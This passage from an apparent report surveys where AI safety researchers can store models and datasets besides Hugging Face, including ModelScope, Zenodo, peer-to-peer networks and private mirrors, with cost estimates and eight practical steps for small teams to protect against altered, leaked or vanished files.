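Other services look separate but fetch their files from Hugging Face. One example is Olares, which makes software for running apps on a home server. In *Model Consoles*, a discussion on its support forum, a user complains that a model has stopped working. The model's uploader had deleted one file from Hugging Face, and Olares had to withdraw that version of the model temporarily.

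Hosts share less visible things too:

- Separate websites often rent computers from the same few cloud companies. In October 2025 a fault in one group of Amazon's data centres disrupted a large number of unrelated services.
- The same few programs open model files from every host, whatever flaws those programs have.
- Researchers often keep access tokens for all their accounts on one laptop. An infostealer on that laptop could give a thief control of every copy.
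- Hugging Face, GitHub and Kaggle all belong to American companies, so one American law could reach all three.

### Where else can files go?

**ModelScope** is the largest alternative for Chinese models. *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a report from ModelScope, listed more than 170,000 models, nearly 30,000 datasets and over 25 million users in April. By November, China Economic Net reported more than 33 million developers but only "more than 120,000" models, possibly because the two reports count models differently. ModelScope has 4% to 6% as many models as Hugging Face, depending on which count is used, and about 6% as many datasets.

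What ModelScope hosts matters more than its size. Dai and colleagues list Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several leading Chinese research institutes among its contributors. A researcher who lost access to the original Qwen models on Hugging Face could probably find them on ModelScope. It is less certain that they could find versions altered to remove refusals, because ModelScope operates under Chinese regulation. MindStudio expects much uncensored or experimental work to fit poorly there.

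Most downloads still seem to come from Hugging Face, even for Chinese models. China.org.cn's *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (2026) reports that Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads worldwide by August, about 2.05 billion of them on Hugging Face in 2026 alone. If the two counts are comparable, at most about a third of the downloads came from other hosts, since the remainder also includes Hugging Face downloads from earlier years.

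Zenodo, a free research archive that CERN runs in Switzerland, suits safety datasets better. It gives each deposit a permanent identifier that papers can cite. To change the files, authors normally have to publish a new version with its own identifier, so readers can tell which version a paper used. The standard limit is 50 GB per deposit, which is plenty for a set of test prompts but too little for many large models. Zenodo doesn't specialise in AI, so it is unlikely to scan model files as Hugging Face does.

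Many universities and countries also run research archives. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive in France, collects public code repositories from GitHub and other sites, so it may already have a benchmark's scripts, but it isn't designed to store model weights. No good figures exist for how many safety datasets have copies in any of these archives.

**Peer-to-peer networks** have no central host. Users download pieces of a file from one another and check each piece against a hash, so they can reject altered pieces from strangers. The French company Mistral released some of its first models this way in 2023. AI-Radar describes a newer network for model weights, Noema Atlas, whose developers present it as protection against a national ban on certain models.

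A peer-to-peer file is available only while somebody keeps sharing it. Thousands of people might share a famous model, but a test set with ten users is most likely to disappear because nobody may keep sharing it. Peer-to-peer networks also provide no way to recall a dangerous file, so LAION couldn't have withdrawn its image dataset from one.

Companies' private mirrors probably hold more copies than all the public alternatives, though outsiders can't count them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that a company may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and never return to the public version. Cloud services do this too. These copies keep the company running during an outage, and can help everyone else if the licence allows the company to republish them. A mirror gives much less protection if it automatically fetches the latest version of whatever staff request.

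Copying a whole hub would be expensive. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing just the 2.56 petabytes in Hugging Face's GGUF repositories would cost about $51,000 a month, and those repositories are only 7% of the total. The bill would also grow quickly, since Hugging Face (2026) reports that its model and dataset counts both nearly doubled in 2025.

Safety researchers need only a tiny part of this. The 100 GB recommended for Inspect Evals, plus 50 GGUF models of average size (11 GB each), comes to 650 GB, or about $13 a month at the same price. Serving the files to many people would cost more. A few universities could share a mirror of the field's main test sets and classifiers for less than the price of one graphics processor, as long as somebody took responsibility for maintaining it.

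### What a small team can do

A team of three or four people can protect its own work in a few hours, even though it can't run a hub. The steps deal first with altered files, then with leaks, and finally with files that disappear.

1. **Record what each study uses.** On the day the team first downloads a model, dataset or judge, it should write down the revision and the file's hash. It should print the hashes in the paper or its appendix. This takes minutes, and it lets the team check a copy from any other host later.

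2. **Work from one checked copy.** KIberblick advises teams to distribute exactly the file they have checked, preferably through an internal store, and to check every new version again. This also prevents two colleagues from testing different versions under the same name.

3. **Check who published a file.** The safest route is to follow a link from the developer's own website. The account behind two of the malicious models in November had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, so a familiar model name proves little.

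4. **Give each machine only the access it needs.** A computer that runs tests usually needs a token that can read a few repositories and change none. Tokens that can change files should be on a different machine, and ideally no single laptop should hold them for every host.

5. **Keep secret questions in as few places as possible.** The team can store them on its own encrypted disk, with one encrypted backup elsewhere and the key in a third place. A private repository on a hub is convenient but exposes the questions to a break-in there.

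6. **Save everything a published result depends on.** This includes the software, the judge and the model's answers as well as the test set. One copy should be on a disk that is normally disconnected, so that a stolen password can't be used to delete it.

7. **Try working without the hub.** The download library has an offline setting, which TensorFeed, a site that tracks outages, recommends when the hub is down. Running one test in this mode shows which files are missing while there is still time to fetch them.

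8. **Put public data in a second, different place.** For most safety datasets, a free deposit on Zenodo is enough. The team should upload the same files it used, list their hashes and link the two copies to each other. It should leave out anything that the licence forbids it to share or that would be dangerous in public.

If a team has time only to record file hashes or to keep a second copy, it should probably record the hashes. It can still look for another copy after a hub fails, but it can't record the original hash of a file that has already changed.
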